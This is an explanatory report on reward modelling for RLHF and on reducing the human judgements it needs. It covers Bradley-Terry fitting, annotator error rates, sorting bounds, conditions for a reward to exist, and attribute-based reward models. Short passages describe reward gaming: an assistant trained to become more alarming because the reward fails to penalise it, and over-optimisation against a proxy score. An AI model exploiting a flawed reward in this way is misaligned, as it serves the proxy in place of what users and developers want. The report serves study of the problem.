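# Reducing the number of human judgements needed to specify a reward model

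## Reward models and the human judgements behind them

A reward model is a function that takes something an AI system has done, such as a chatbot's reply to a question, and returns a number. Developers then train the system to produce replies with higher numbers through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error from the rewards it receives. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward model as a proxy for the designer's aims, so if the proxy is good, a system that maximises the number also does what the designer wanted.

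Engineers can sometimes write a reward function by hand. Yu and colleagues note that the reward in a standard simulated walking task combines survival and forward movement with a penalty for effort. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for a tactful letter or a sound answer to a medical question, so developers of language models mostly fit the function to people's judgements instead. The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer trains a language model on examples of good replies, shows people pairs of replies to the same prompt and asks which is better, fits a reward model to their answers, and then trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The fitting usually takes thousands of comparisons and sometimes millions. Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, so it is useful to know how many are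 needed.

### From comparisons to a score

A pairwise comparison yields a winner and no number. The standard way to get from winners to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is the assumption that the probability of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, through the logistic function. Writing $r(x,y)$ for the reward of reply $y$ to prompt $x$:

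$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose reply A has a reward of 2.0 and reply B a reward of 0.9. The gap is 1.1, and $\sigma(1.1)$ is about 0.75, so an annotator should pick A about three times in four. Rewards of 102.0 and 100.9 would give the same probability, so comparisons determine the rewards only up to an added constant, as Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics*.

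The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it until the answers people gave are as probable as possible, which means maximising the sum of $\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all comparisons. If people compared replies A and B a hundred times and chose A 75 times, the best-fitting gap between the two scores would be $\ln(75/25)$, or about 1.1. In practice most pairs are compared only once. Fitting still works because the reward model is a neural network that computes every score from the same internal features, so an answer about one pair also changes the scores of replies that nobody has compared.

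The assumption is convenient but not quite true. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list two ways it fails. People's preferences are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), typically because a different attribute decides each comparison, and different annotators want different things. No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences, so the fitted scores are a compromise.

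The developer then trains the language model against the fitted score. In Raheja and Pochhi's version, training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model's replies have drifted from the starting model's. The exact solution is to multiply the starting model's probability for each reply by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reply's score, and rescale. If reply A scores 1.1 higher than reply B, the odds of A against B triple when $\beta = 1$ and grow by a factor of about 60,000 when $\beta = 0.1$, so a modest error in the fitted score can make the model almost certain to favour one reply over the other.

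Results from the company Skywork AI give an idea of what is at stake. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started from a small language model that averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Training it against one of their new reward models raised the average to 40.9. Training it against one of the company's earlier reward models lowered it to 31.6, which is worse than not having done the reinforcement learning at all. (Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly, but the most common of them rests on the same formula and needs the same human answers.)

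### What a judgement costs

This report counts each answer from one person as one judgement. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists forms of answer besides a choice between two replies: ratings of a single reply, five- and eight-point scales for how much better one reply is than another, thumbs up or down, and picking one reply from many. He adds that nearly everyone reduces the answers to a chosen and a rejected reply before training. A rule that a doctor states also counts as one judgement, although stating it may take her much longer than clicking on a reply. Reducing the number of judgements therefore does not necessarily save hours or money.

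For the Skywork dataset, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained their reward models on a curated 26 million. Humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 of the pairs, and language models and earlier reward models sorted the rest. The number of human-verified pairs is probably well below 500,000, because fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, or about 80,000 to 120,000 in total. The team's own annotators therefore checked at most 2% of the 26 million pairs, and probably less than half a percent. Some of the public pairs came with older human labels, but the team put all of those in its first stage, which held fewer than a million pairs.

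Liu and colleagues estimate that each of those labels took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between \$0.10 and \$0.70. At those prices, 100,000 labels would cost between \$10,000 and \$70,000, though this slightly understates the cost of a fully paid effort, since some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay. Outside contractors cost more. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about \$500,000 and says that buyers throw out much of the first batches while they are still working out what to ask for.

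Cheap labels can also add little to a reward model. Liu and colleagues had annotators curate training pairs under different conditions. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points. It rose by 1.1 points when they also had a written description of what a good reply to that prompt would need, and by 3.2 points when they could also check facts and run code with search engines and language models. Annotators who were not experts in the field could not judge some of the pairs. For a medical assistant, the annotators would presumably have to be clinicians, paid at clinicians' rates, and a short elicitation is most attractive in such cases.

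Human judgements also contain errors. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this directly in a small test, in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time, but only 58.6% of the time (17 of 29) where their original preference had been slight. If each person has a settled preference and answers against it with probability $p$, independently each time, two answers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 68% then means $p$ is 20%, and agreement of 58.6% means it is about 29%. Liu and colleagues' data imply similar error rates, as annotators working without language-model tools matched the team's verified labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. One wrong answer in four is a reasonable working estimate, though perhaps a little pessimistic for clear-cut pairs.

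Asking again averages out independent errors, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several sources of error that repetition would not remove. Annotators tend to mistake longer answers for more helpful ones and fluent wrong answers for right ones, and their standards drift over time. An annotator may also have no preference to report, and an answer produced on the spot can look exactly like a considered one. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a developer who treats an answer as data assumes that the person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling people who disagree recovers the true signal.

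### A medical assistant with sixteen kinds of reply

For an example small enough to count, suppose an assistant answers medical questions and each reply is described by four yes/no attributes: whether it is accurate, whether it states its uncertainty, whether it urges the user to see a doctor, and whether it is short. This gives $2^4 = 16$ kinds of reply. Suppose also that there are two contexts, an emergency (someone describes crushing chest pain) and a routine question (someone has had a cold for three days), since what makes a good reply plausibly differs between them.

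If nothing is known in advance about how a person would rank the 16 kinds in one context, there are $16!$ possible rankings, about 21 trillion. Each yes/no answer can at best halve the number of rankings still possible, so $k$ answers can distinguish at most $2^k$ rankings. Since $\log_2(16!)$ is about 44.3, distinguishing all the rankings takes at least 45 answers per context, or 90 in all.

This is a lower bound, and pairwise comparisons require slightly more than it. Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, proved by exhaustive computer search that sorting 16 items takes 46 comparisons in the worst case, so the exact figure for two contexts is 92.

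Wrong answers cost much more than that. An answer that is wrong with probability $p$ carries only

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, the quantity on which Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, build their analysis. At $p = 1/4$ this is about 0.19 bits, less than a fifth of what a reliable answer gives. Dividing 44.3 by it raises the floor to roughly 235 answers per context. Only 120 different pairs exist among 16 kinds of reply, so this amounts to asking about every pair twice.

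| Share of answers that are wrong | Bits per answer | Minimum answers per context | Both contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 45 | 90 |
| 20% | 0.28 | about 160 | about 320 |
| 25% | 0.19 | about 235 | about 470 |
| 29% | 0.13 | about 340 | about 680 |

These numbers are somewhat low if the goal is an exact ranking. Gu and Xu show that sorting needs additional comparisons to confirm the order of neighbouring items. When a quarter of the answers are wrong, this adds about 24% in the limit of very long lists. Their result also assumes that asking the same question again gives an independent answer. If every pair can be compared only once, they note, no procedure can reliably sort a long list correctly. A developer whose annotators share a bias towards long replies is in much the same position, because additional annotators repeat the same mistake. The constant error rate is also a simplification,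 since under the Bradley-Terry model people err mostly on near-ties, where a mistake matters less.

The minimum number of judgements also rises steeply with the number of attributes. Ten yes/no attributes make 1,024 kinds of reply, and specifying an arbitrary ranking of them takes nearly 8,800 error-free answers per context. A reward model that reads raw text has even more to learn, because the comparisons must show which features matter as well as how they rank. This helps explain why ordinary reward modelling needs so much data.

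### Three ways to need fewer

The bound of 45 assumes that all 21 trillion rankings are equally plausible, including one that puts short, inaccurate replies at the top for an emergency. Nobody believes this, so one way to need fewer judgements is to assume structure in the preferences. Suppose a clinician says that in an emergency, a reply that urges seeing a doctor is better than an otherwise identical one that doesn't. If this holds whatever the other three attributes are, her one statement settles eight pairs. Assigning weights to the attributes would go further and fix the whole ranking with a handful of numbers. Both approaches depend on the assumed structure being correct. If urging a doctor's visit helps in some replies and not in others, the clinician's statement will have settled some of the eight pairs wrongly, and nobody will find out unless someone asks about those pairs.

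Another way to reduce the number of judgements is to get more information from each one. A yes/no answer conveys at most one bit, but a ranking of four replies conveys up to 4.6, and an explanation of a choice may convey even more. The amount also depends on which question is asked. Shen and colleagues show that under the Bradley-Terry model the information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is here the probability that the first reply wins. This product is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when the outcome is 99% certain. They compare the lopsided case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. This approach assumes that people can give the richer answers accurately, and that whoever picks the questions already has a fair idea of which ones have uncertain answers.

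The remaining way to reduce the number of human judgements is to bring in knowledge from elsewhere. Skywork did this on a large scale. Among its 26 million pairs, language models that had been shown examples of the human labels decided most of the pairs that needed a fresh decision. A language model trained on a great deal of text about what people want from medical advice could likewise rank many of the 16 kinds of reply before anyone asked a clinician. But its ranking might not match that of these particular clinicians, and the developer may need the judgements saved on labelling to check whether it does.

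These approaches can be combined, usually in a natural order. Whoever specifies the reward model first decides what the reward must determine, since a ranking alone may not be enough to train on, and then chooses the attributes and a way of scoring replies on them. They then write conditional statements about those attributes and convert the statements into numbers. If comparisons are still necessary, they can get more information from each one by asking people for their reasons and by choosing which comparisons to ask about. A language model can then extend the answers to cases that no person has judged. Finally, they check the finished reward model against human judgements that were not used to build it, which also count towards the total number of judgements.

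## What a reward has to settle before it can be used

A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to expressions in a language, which get their meaning from something outside them. Rewards get theirs from a set of preferences, so two reward functions mean the same thing if they represent the same preferences. How much of the information in the number matters depends on how the developer will use it, so the developer should decide on that use before collecting any human judgements.

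In the least demanding use of a reward, a developer generates several replies to one prompt and shows the user the one that scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters here, so replacing 0.2, 3 and 50 with 1, 2 and 3 would lead to the same pick. Scores that convey only an order form an ordinal scale.

Training needs more than an order. Suppose someone describes crushing chest pain and the assistant has three possible replies: it can tell the person to call an ambulance, explain the possible causes accurately without urging any action, or wrongly reassure them. Two reward functions agree on that order. The lenient one treats leaving out the ambulance as a minor fault, and the strict one treats it as nearly as bad as false reassurance. If the starting model gives each reply a third of the time, the formula from the previous section (starting probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled)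 gives the following results for $\beta = 1$:

| Reply | Lenient reward | Probability after training | Strict reward | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | 2.0 | 49.0% | 2.0 | 77.8% |
| Accurate, no urging | 1.9 | 44.4% | 0.1 | 11.6% |
| False reassurance | 0 | 6.6% | 0 | 10.5% |

With a weaker pull towards the starting model ($\beta = 0.1$), the lenient reward still trains an assistant that leaves out the advice to call an ambulance 27% of the time, while the strict one trains an assistant that almost never does. The two rewards can also rank two finished models differently. Suppose one model always gives the accurate reply without urging, and another says to call an ambulance 60% of the time and falsely reassures 40% of the time. The first model's average reward is 1.9 on the lenient scale and 0.1 on the strict one, while the second's is 1.2 on both.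 The lenient scale therefore favours the first model and the strict scale favours the second, even though both scales put the replies in the same order.

Training on expected reward needs an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful but the zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, which the developer tunes anyway.

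However, developers use one $\beta$ for all prompts, so the unit has to be the same for all prompts. A shared unit matters even more when a change to the model makes its replies better on some prompts and worse on others, because the developer then has to know whether a reward gap of 1 in an emergency counts as much as a reward gap of 1 for a three-day cold. The zero point can still differ from prompt to prompt, because the model has no control over which prompt it receives.

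These requirements take very different numbers of judgements to meet. In the example with 16 kinds of reply and two contexts, finding the best kind takes 15 error-free comparisons per context, and a full order takes 46. For an interval scale, one can set the worst kind at 0 and the best at 1, then place the other 14 in between. Finding the worst and best takes 22 comparisons. If each yes/no answer halves the range in which a score can lie, four answers locate it to within a sixteenth of the scale, so placing the other 14 takes 56 more answers. To put both contexts on one scale, a person must also say in which context the gap between best and worst matters more, and by how much, which takes about five further answers.

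| What the developer will do | What the answers must determine | Error-free answers, both contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the best of the 16 kinds | The top kind in each context | 30 |
| Pick the best of whichever replies are available | The order in each context | 92 |
| Train on expected reward, each context by itself | The gaps in each context | about 156 |
| Trade one context against the other | All gaps in one unit | about 161 |

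The last step needs few judgements only because there are two contexts. Each additional context needs its own exchange rate, which ordinary comparisons never provide because both replies answer the same prompt.

### When a reward exists

All of this assumes that some reward fits the preferences. For one person and a finite list of replies, one does if the person can compare any two replies and the preferences are transitive, meaning that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The replies can then be put in order and numbered, and those numbers serve as the reward. Transitivity is also why sorting can settle all 120 pairs with 46 comparisons, since the rest follow from the answers already given.

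Groups can violate transitivity even if each member satisfies it. Suppose three clinicians rank three replies as follows:

- Clinician 1: A, B, C
- Clinician 2: B, C, A
- Clinician 3: C, A, B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities because they form a circle, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when no pair is tied, a reward can rank every pair as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The "if" direction is simple, since without ties or cycles the majority preferences are themselves a ranking. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so it is enough to check triples.

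With three replies there are six possible rankings, and in a simulation about 6% of the ways to divide a population among those rankings produced a cycle. The paper proves that the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially as the number of replies grows. The proof covers people who rank at random and a model in which some replies are systematically more popular. But the popularity weights must stay within fixed bounds as the list grows, so a long list contains many replies of nearly equal popularity, and a cycle among three of those does little harm. The result also shows only that at least one cycle is likely, and a reward that gets one triple wrong can still rank nearly every other pair as the majority does.

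The Bradley-Terry model's best fit to the clinicians' cycle gives all three replies the same score and predicts a 50% chance for each pair, although the true figure is 67%. This is arguably a fair compromise. Liu, Long and colleagues instead favour modelling the probability of preference for each pair directly and training a language model whose replies are preferred at least half the time over those of any rival. This can represent cycles, but in the 16-reply example it requires 120 probabilities per context instead of 15 score differences, so it is poorly suited to a short elicitation unless something else links the probabilities.

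An interval scale requires stronger conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates the four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave in the 1940s. They concern preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. Lotteries suit language models because the models draw their replies at random.

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
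- **Transitivity:** the preferences contain no cycles.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If and only if preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery correctly, and it is unique apart from its zero and unit. The continuity condition also shows where the numbers come from. In the chest-pain example, the lenient reward represents someone who finds the reply without urging exactly as good as a 95% chance of the ambulance reply and a 5% chance of false reassurance. For the strict reward, the break-even chance of the ambulance reply is 5%. (Lotteries are also a way of asking people for these magnitudes, which a later section takes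 up.)

Goals that look reasonable can violate independence. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful model whose rate of harmful replies is at most 1%. Model A has a harm rate of 1% and a helpfulness of 5, and model B has a harm rate of 2% and a helpfulness of 9. Only A meets the limit, so the developer prefers it. Model C is never harmful and has a helpfulness of 5. A half-and-half mixture of A and C has a harm rate of 0.5% and a helpfulness of 5, while the same mixture of B and C has a harm rate of 1% and a helpfulness of 7. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the developer now prefers the one with B. Bowling and colleagues use a case with the same structure to show that goals with constraints on averages do not always fit their account. No reward expresses such a limit exactly, though a penalty for each harmful reply approximates it.

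### Why comparisons can select the wrong model

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that the usual data, comparisons between replies to the same prompt, don't contain enough information to choose between models. Their proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers could agree about which reply is better on each prompt but prefer different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Both would give identical answers to every comparison, so an algorithm that sees only those answers, however many it sees, would return the same model for both developers and be wrong for one of them.

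Comparisons can show how much better one option is than another, because people make fewer mistakes when the gap is large. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows in theory that if errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and the data are unlimited, noisy comparisons reveal more about a reward than error-free ones, since an annotator who never errs gives the same answer for a small gap as for a large one.

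Whitfill and Slocum object that error rates measure how obvious a difference is, not how much it matters. Nearly everyone will prefer a reply without a glaring spelling mistake to the same reply with it, and correct health advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both gaps the same size. They also point out that an error rate can't be estimated from a single comparison per pair, and repeating comparisons would require many more judgements. The gap of 1.1 estimated earlier from 75 choices out of 100 has a standard error of about 0.23. If 99 of the 100 choices agree, the estimate is 4.6 with a standard error of about 1. Error rates are therefore an unreliable way to estimate magnitudes when the aim is to save judgements.

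Their solution is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such answers from five people, who reported that naming a sum made each item take 6 to 10% longer. In the most direct test, annotators also said which of two models they preferred overall, which was feasible because the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the sums favoured the right model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for training on the comparisons alone. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which the first was right in 44 and the second in 16 (some cases were ties, in which either answer counted as right).

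So the failure the theorem describes is real, but it was infrequent in this test, and comparisons alone were usually good enough. The case for magnitudes looks stronger in a simulation that used a reward model as the annotator. Training on exact differences achieved more after 2,000 steps than training on winners did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that magnitudes would be worth collecting even if a developer could collect only a tenth as many of them as comparisons. Going by the step counts, the fraction would be a seventh, and the simulated annotator made no errors, so the saving with real people is probably smaller.

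With real annotators and full training, the two methods produced the preferred reply about equally often (51.6% against 51.1%). The money-based method did better when the researchers weighted cases by the sums offered, at 56.7% against 52.8%, and worse on purely stylistic differences, so it mostly moved effort from unimportant prompts to important ones. No money changed hands, and the method assumes that a sum means the same to an annotator whatever it buys. Still, collecting a magnitude seems worthwhile, since it takes only a tenth more time than a bare comparison.

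### Behaviour that unfolds over time

An assistant that holds a long conversation or carries out a task takes many steps, and a reward for each step has to add up to a value for the whole. The standard assumption is that the value of a course of events is a discounted sum,

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the system does, and the discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. This assumption saves a great many judgements. Suppose the assistant replies twice, with 16 kinds of reply each time. If the values add up, 32 numbers describe every conversation. If they don't, each of the 256 combinations may need its own number.

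Many different step-by-step rewards also lead to the same behaviour, and nobody needs to ask questions to tell them apart. The best-known case is potential shaping. Give every situation $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, with zero for the end of the task, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Phi$ is 5 once the assistant knows the symptoms and 0 otherwise. Learning the symptoms then gives a bonus of 4.5. Moving to the end one step later gives a bonus of $-5$, which is worth $-4.5$ after discounting, so the two cancel. In general, everything cancels except $-\Phi$ of the starting situation, which the assistant's choices can't affect, so the best policy (the rule for what to do in each situation) stays the same. A bonus that isn't cancelled later could change the best policy by rewarding the assistant for asking about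 symptoms over and over.

Skalse and colleagues worked out what remains unknown about a reward even with unlimited data of a given kind, and whether that uncertainty affects finding the best policy in the same environment.

| Unlimited data | What stays unknown about the reward | Enough for the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of stretches of behaviour, with Bradley-Terry errors | Only the rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
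| Comparisons of whole courses of events, with Bradley-Terry errors | Potential shaping (with equal $\Phi$ at every start) and the rewards of steps that never occur | Yes |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole courses of events | The same, and the unit | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | At least the unit, and in some environments everything but the order and the zero | Not if outcomes are random |

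The guarantee covers only the environment in which people gave their answers. It can fail for rewards learned from demonstrations of good behaviour, because demonstrations depend only on an action's average reward over its possible outcomes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the odds of those outcomes change, the data may place no limit on how the learned reward rates the affected actions. Their results also assume that people's errors follow the formula exactly and that data are unlimited, so they are a best case for a short elicitation.

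Some goals do not fit a sum of rewards at all. Suppose an assistant gives two doses in a conversation, and the developer wants it to use metric units both times or imperial units both times. If each reward depends only on the current reply, the scores of the two consistent conversations add up to

$$(m_1 + m_2) + (i_1 + i_2)$$

where $m_1$ is the reward for metric units in the first reply, and so on. The scores of the two inconsistent conversations, $(m_1 + i_2) + (i_1 + m_2)$, add up to exactly the same total. The consistent conversations therefore cannot both score higher than the inconsistent ones. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that gaps of this sort exist whether the developer's goal is a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of courses of events. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable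 reward for a given environment, or report that none exists.

Bowling and colleagues show that a reward that depends only on the latest step exists if and only if preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions and a fifth, which such goals violate. The fifth condition requires that putting the same step before two possible continuations multiplies the gap in value between them by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. This factor may depend on the step but not on the continuations. In the example, a metric continuation is better than an imperial one after a metric start but worse after an imperial start, and multiplying the gap by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot reverse which continuation is better.

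The remedy is to let the reward depend on the history. Bowling and colleagues note that the four original conditions are then sufficient, since one can define the reward for a step as the change in the value of the history so far. A reward model that reads a whole conversation before scoring it already does this, so the limit matters mainly for systems that receive a reward at each step and keep little record of earlier steps. However, letting the reward depend on the history may require 256 numbers again instead of 32. A developer who wants to keep the sum can instead add the one relevant fact, such as which units the assistant used before, to the description of the situation.

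### Values without a common scale

Completeness is the condition that philosophers dispute most. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were exactly equal, an additional \$100 for emigrating would make the person prefer to emigrate, and for many people it plainly would not. A single number per option cannot represent this, because unequal numbers imply a preference, and equal numbers imply that any improvement to one option would create a preference. A clinician might be in this position when comparing a blunt reply about a poor prognosis with a gentle one that leaves some of it unsaid.

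Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, and conclude that a utility function can at best approximate them. They suggest representations that leave some pairs unranked, such as a separate score for each value, ranges instead of single numbers, or the conditional preference networks described in a later section. They would restrict reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other.

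A defender of scalar rewards can answer that the assistant has to send some reply, and choosing one makes the trade-off anyway. Whitfill and Slocum found an example when they tracked 100 held-out items while training a model directly on comparisons. The average fit improved, but the fit on 27% of the items got worse, although nobody had decided that it should. Writing the trade-off down as a number at least lets people inspect it and object. Bowling and colleagues add that keeping several rewards gains expressive power only by giving up at least one of the rationality conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves grant that reward functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a long list of comparisons would give little guidance in a new situation.

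This seems right for most of what a medical assistant does, since clinicians weigh accuracy against brevity all the time. It is less convincing for the hard cases, because the defender's answer justifies making a choice but does not show that the annotators' answers support any particular choice. An annotator who cannot compare two replies but has to pick one may choose almost at random. The fitted model then gives the two replies nearly equal scores, and a trivial advantage in length or tone decides which one the system learns to give. Letting annotators answer "I can't compare these" takes no more judgements than forcing a choice, and shows the developer where someone still has to set a policy.

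## Choosing the attributes and scoring them

Once a developer knows whether the reward has to supply an order or an interval scale, the next decision is which attributes the reward may depend on, since it will ignore everything else about a reply. The simplest reward over attributes is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = w_1 a_1(x,y) + w_2 a_2(x,y) + \dots + w_K a_K(x,y)$$

Here $a_k(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ on attribute $k$, and $w_k$ is that attribute's weight. Human judgements only have to determine the weights, so the number of unknowns depends on the number of attributes, not the number of possible replies.

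Each comparison rules out some weights. If a clinician prefers a long, accurate reply to a short, inaccurate one that is otherwise the same, accuracy must have a larger weight than brevity. Her answer therefore settles all four such pairs among the 16 kinds of reply. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) turns this into a procedure in which the designer first fixes the terms of the sum, and each answer then narrows the set of weights that still fit.

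In the 16-reply example, only 5,376 of the 21 trillion rankings can arise from adding up four weights. Telling those apart takes at least 13 error-free answers per context instead of 45, or about 66 instead of 235 if a quarter of the answers are wrong. The saving grows quickly with the number of attributes:

| Yes/no attributes | Kinds of reply | Minimum answers, any ranking | Minimum answers, weighted sum |
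|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 13 |
| 5 | 32 | 118 | 21 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 8,770 | no more than 117 |

An interval scale also requires fewer answers. It takes four answers to establish which value of each attribute is better, three to find the attribute with the largest weight, and four for each of the other three attributes to find its weight to within a sixteenth of the largest. That makes 19 answers per context, compared with 78 for placing the 16 kinds one by one.

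*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an even lower figure of $p+1$ comparisons for $p$ attributes, but says that real datasets need significantly more. The low figure presumably requires comparisons that reveal exactly how strong each preference is. Simply choosing between two replies can't provide enough information, since with four attributes, five such choices distinguish at most 32 rankings.

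### When the attributes are not enough

The saving depends on an assumption called attribute sufficiency: two replies with the same attribute scores must be equally good. In symbols, for any two replies $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$,

$$a(x,y) = a(x,y') \;\Rightarrow\; r(x,y) = r(x,y')$$

where $a(x,y)$ is the full list of scores. Sufficiency doesn't require the attributes to add up. (Adding them is a further assumption, which fails when attributes interact, and a later section deals with that.) But the list has to cover everything that matters to the people whose preferences the reward represents.

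Two replies to the question about a three-day cold can get the same scores on all four attributes if both are accurate and short, state their uncertainty, and don't urge a visit to the doctor. They then get the same reward whatever the weights are, even if one opens by pointing out that some colds lead to fatal pneumonia. If clinicians prefer the calmer reply nine times in ten, its reward should be about 2.2 higher. A thousand more comparisons would make the weights more precise, but the two rewards would still be equal.

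A missing attribute can also distort the weights of the attributes that are present. Suppose accuracy is worth 2 points in a routine reply, brevity 1.5, and a frightening tone minus 1.5. Half the replies in the data are accurate and half are short, independently of each other. Accurate replies tend to list the serious possibilities, so 80% of them are frightening, compared with 20% of the inaccurate ones. If people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that leaves out tone converges to weights of about 0.96 for accuracy and 1.33 for brevity as comparisons are added, so collecting more of them doesn't correct the error. With these weights, the model ranks a short, inaccurate reply above a long, accurate one, although clinicians prefer the accurate one when both are equally calm.

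Training can make the problem worse. If the reward is higher for responses that urge a doctor's visit, and alarming the reader is an easy way to do that, the assistant will become more alarming because the reward doesn't penalise it.

Real evaluators often seem to care about more than the listed criteria. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) reports that much of the variation in its real-world datasets could not be explained by any function of the criteria scores, linear or otherwise. Some of that unexplained variation is probably noise, because people don't always agree with themselves. One way to tell noise from a missing attribute is to show several clinicians the same pairs of replies, where both replies in a pair have identical scores. If the clinicians mostly pick the same reply, an attribute is missing. If they split about evenly on every pair, the list may be good enough.

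The right attributes can also change with the prompt. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats both the relevant attributes and their weights as specific to each prompt and pair of replies. If every pair had its own weights, this approach would no longer reduce the number of human judgements needed, because a judgement on one pair would give no information about the next. A compromise for the medical assistant is to use separate weights for emergencies and routine questions, which means estimating eight weights instead of four.

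### Asking a language model for the scores

Somebody or something has to score every reply on every attribute. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, were early to give this job to a language model. Their method has three steps:

1. The researchers wrote 13 questions about a reply, such as whether it is factually correct, provides enough detail or is too long.
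2. A language model answered each question separately with a number from 1 to 10. The researchers added the reply's length as a fourteenth attribute and rescaled all the scores to the same average and spread.
3. For each pair of replies that people had compared, the researchers subtracted one list of scores from the other. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts the preferred reply from the differences.

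The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum as the reward. This model has 14 unknowns, whereas the ordinary reward model in the experiments was a neural network with 3 billion parameters. The data were 20,000 comparisons of chatbot replies and 20,000 comparisons of replies to forum posts.

To see how much the result depended on which comparisons were used, Go and colleagues trained two models on separate halves of the data. They used one model to pick the best of up to 256 replies and checked whether the other gave similar scores. The attribute-based models' scores matched closely once each model had more than about 500 comparisons, while ordinary reward models were still inconsistent, especially with little data. This is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, but consistent scores aren't necessarily correct, because two models that lack the same attribute will make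 the same mistakes.

The attribute-based models also generalised better, in the sense that their scores stayed closer to those of established reward models trained on larger datasets. The researchers also tested for over-optimisation, in which selecting more strongly for a high score stops improving the replies. They treated an established reward model's scores as the true scores and used that model to label the training pairs. They then measured whether the true score kept rising as they selected more strongly for high scores from the new model. A correlation of 1 in the table means that the two scores rose together throughout.

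| Reward model | Correlation with the true score (chat / forum) | Win rate (chat / forum) |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 / 0.981 | 81.0% / 67.2% |
| Attributes scored by Flan-T5 (3 billion parameters) | 0.926 / 0.928 | 74.2% / 58.0% |
| Ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5 | 0.665 / 0.057 | 58.8% / 56.4% |

The win rate is how often the reply each model chose as the best of 16 beat a reply chosen at random. The results should be read with some caution. The GPT-3.5 version was tested under much weaker selection than the others, with at most 16 replies instead of 256. Another language model, Claude 2, judged the win rates instead of a person. On the forum data, the difference between the two Flan-T5 versions is well within the margin of error.

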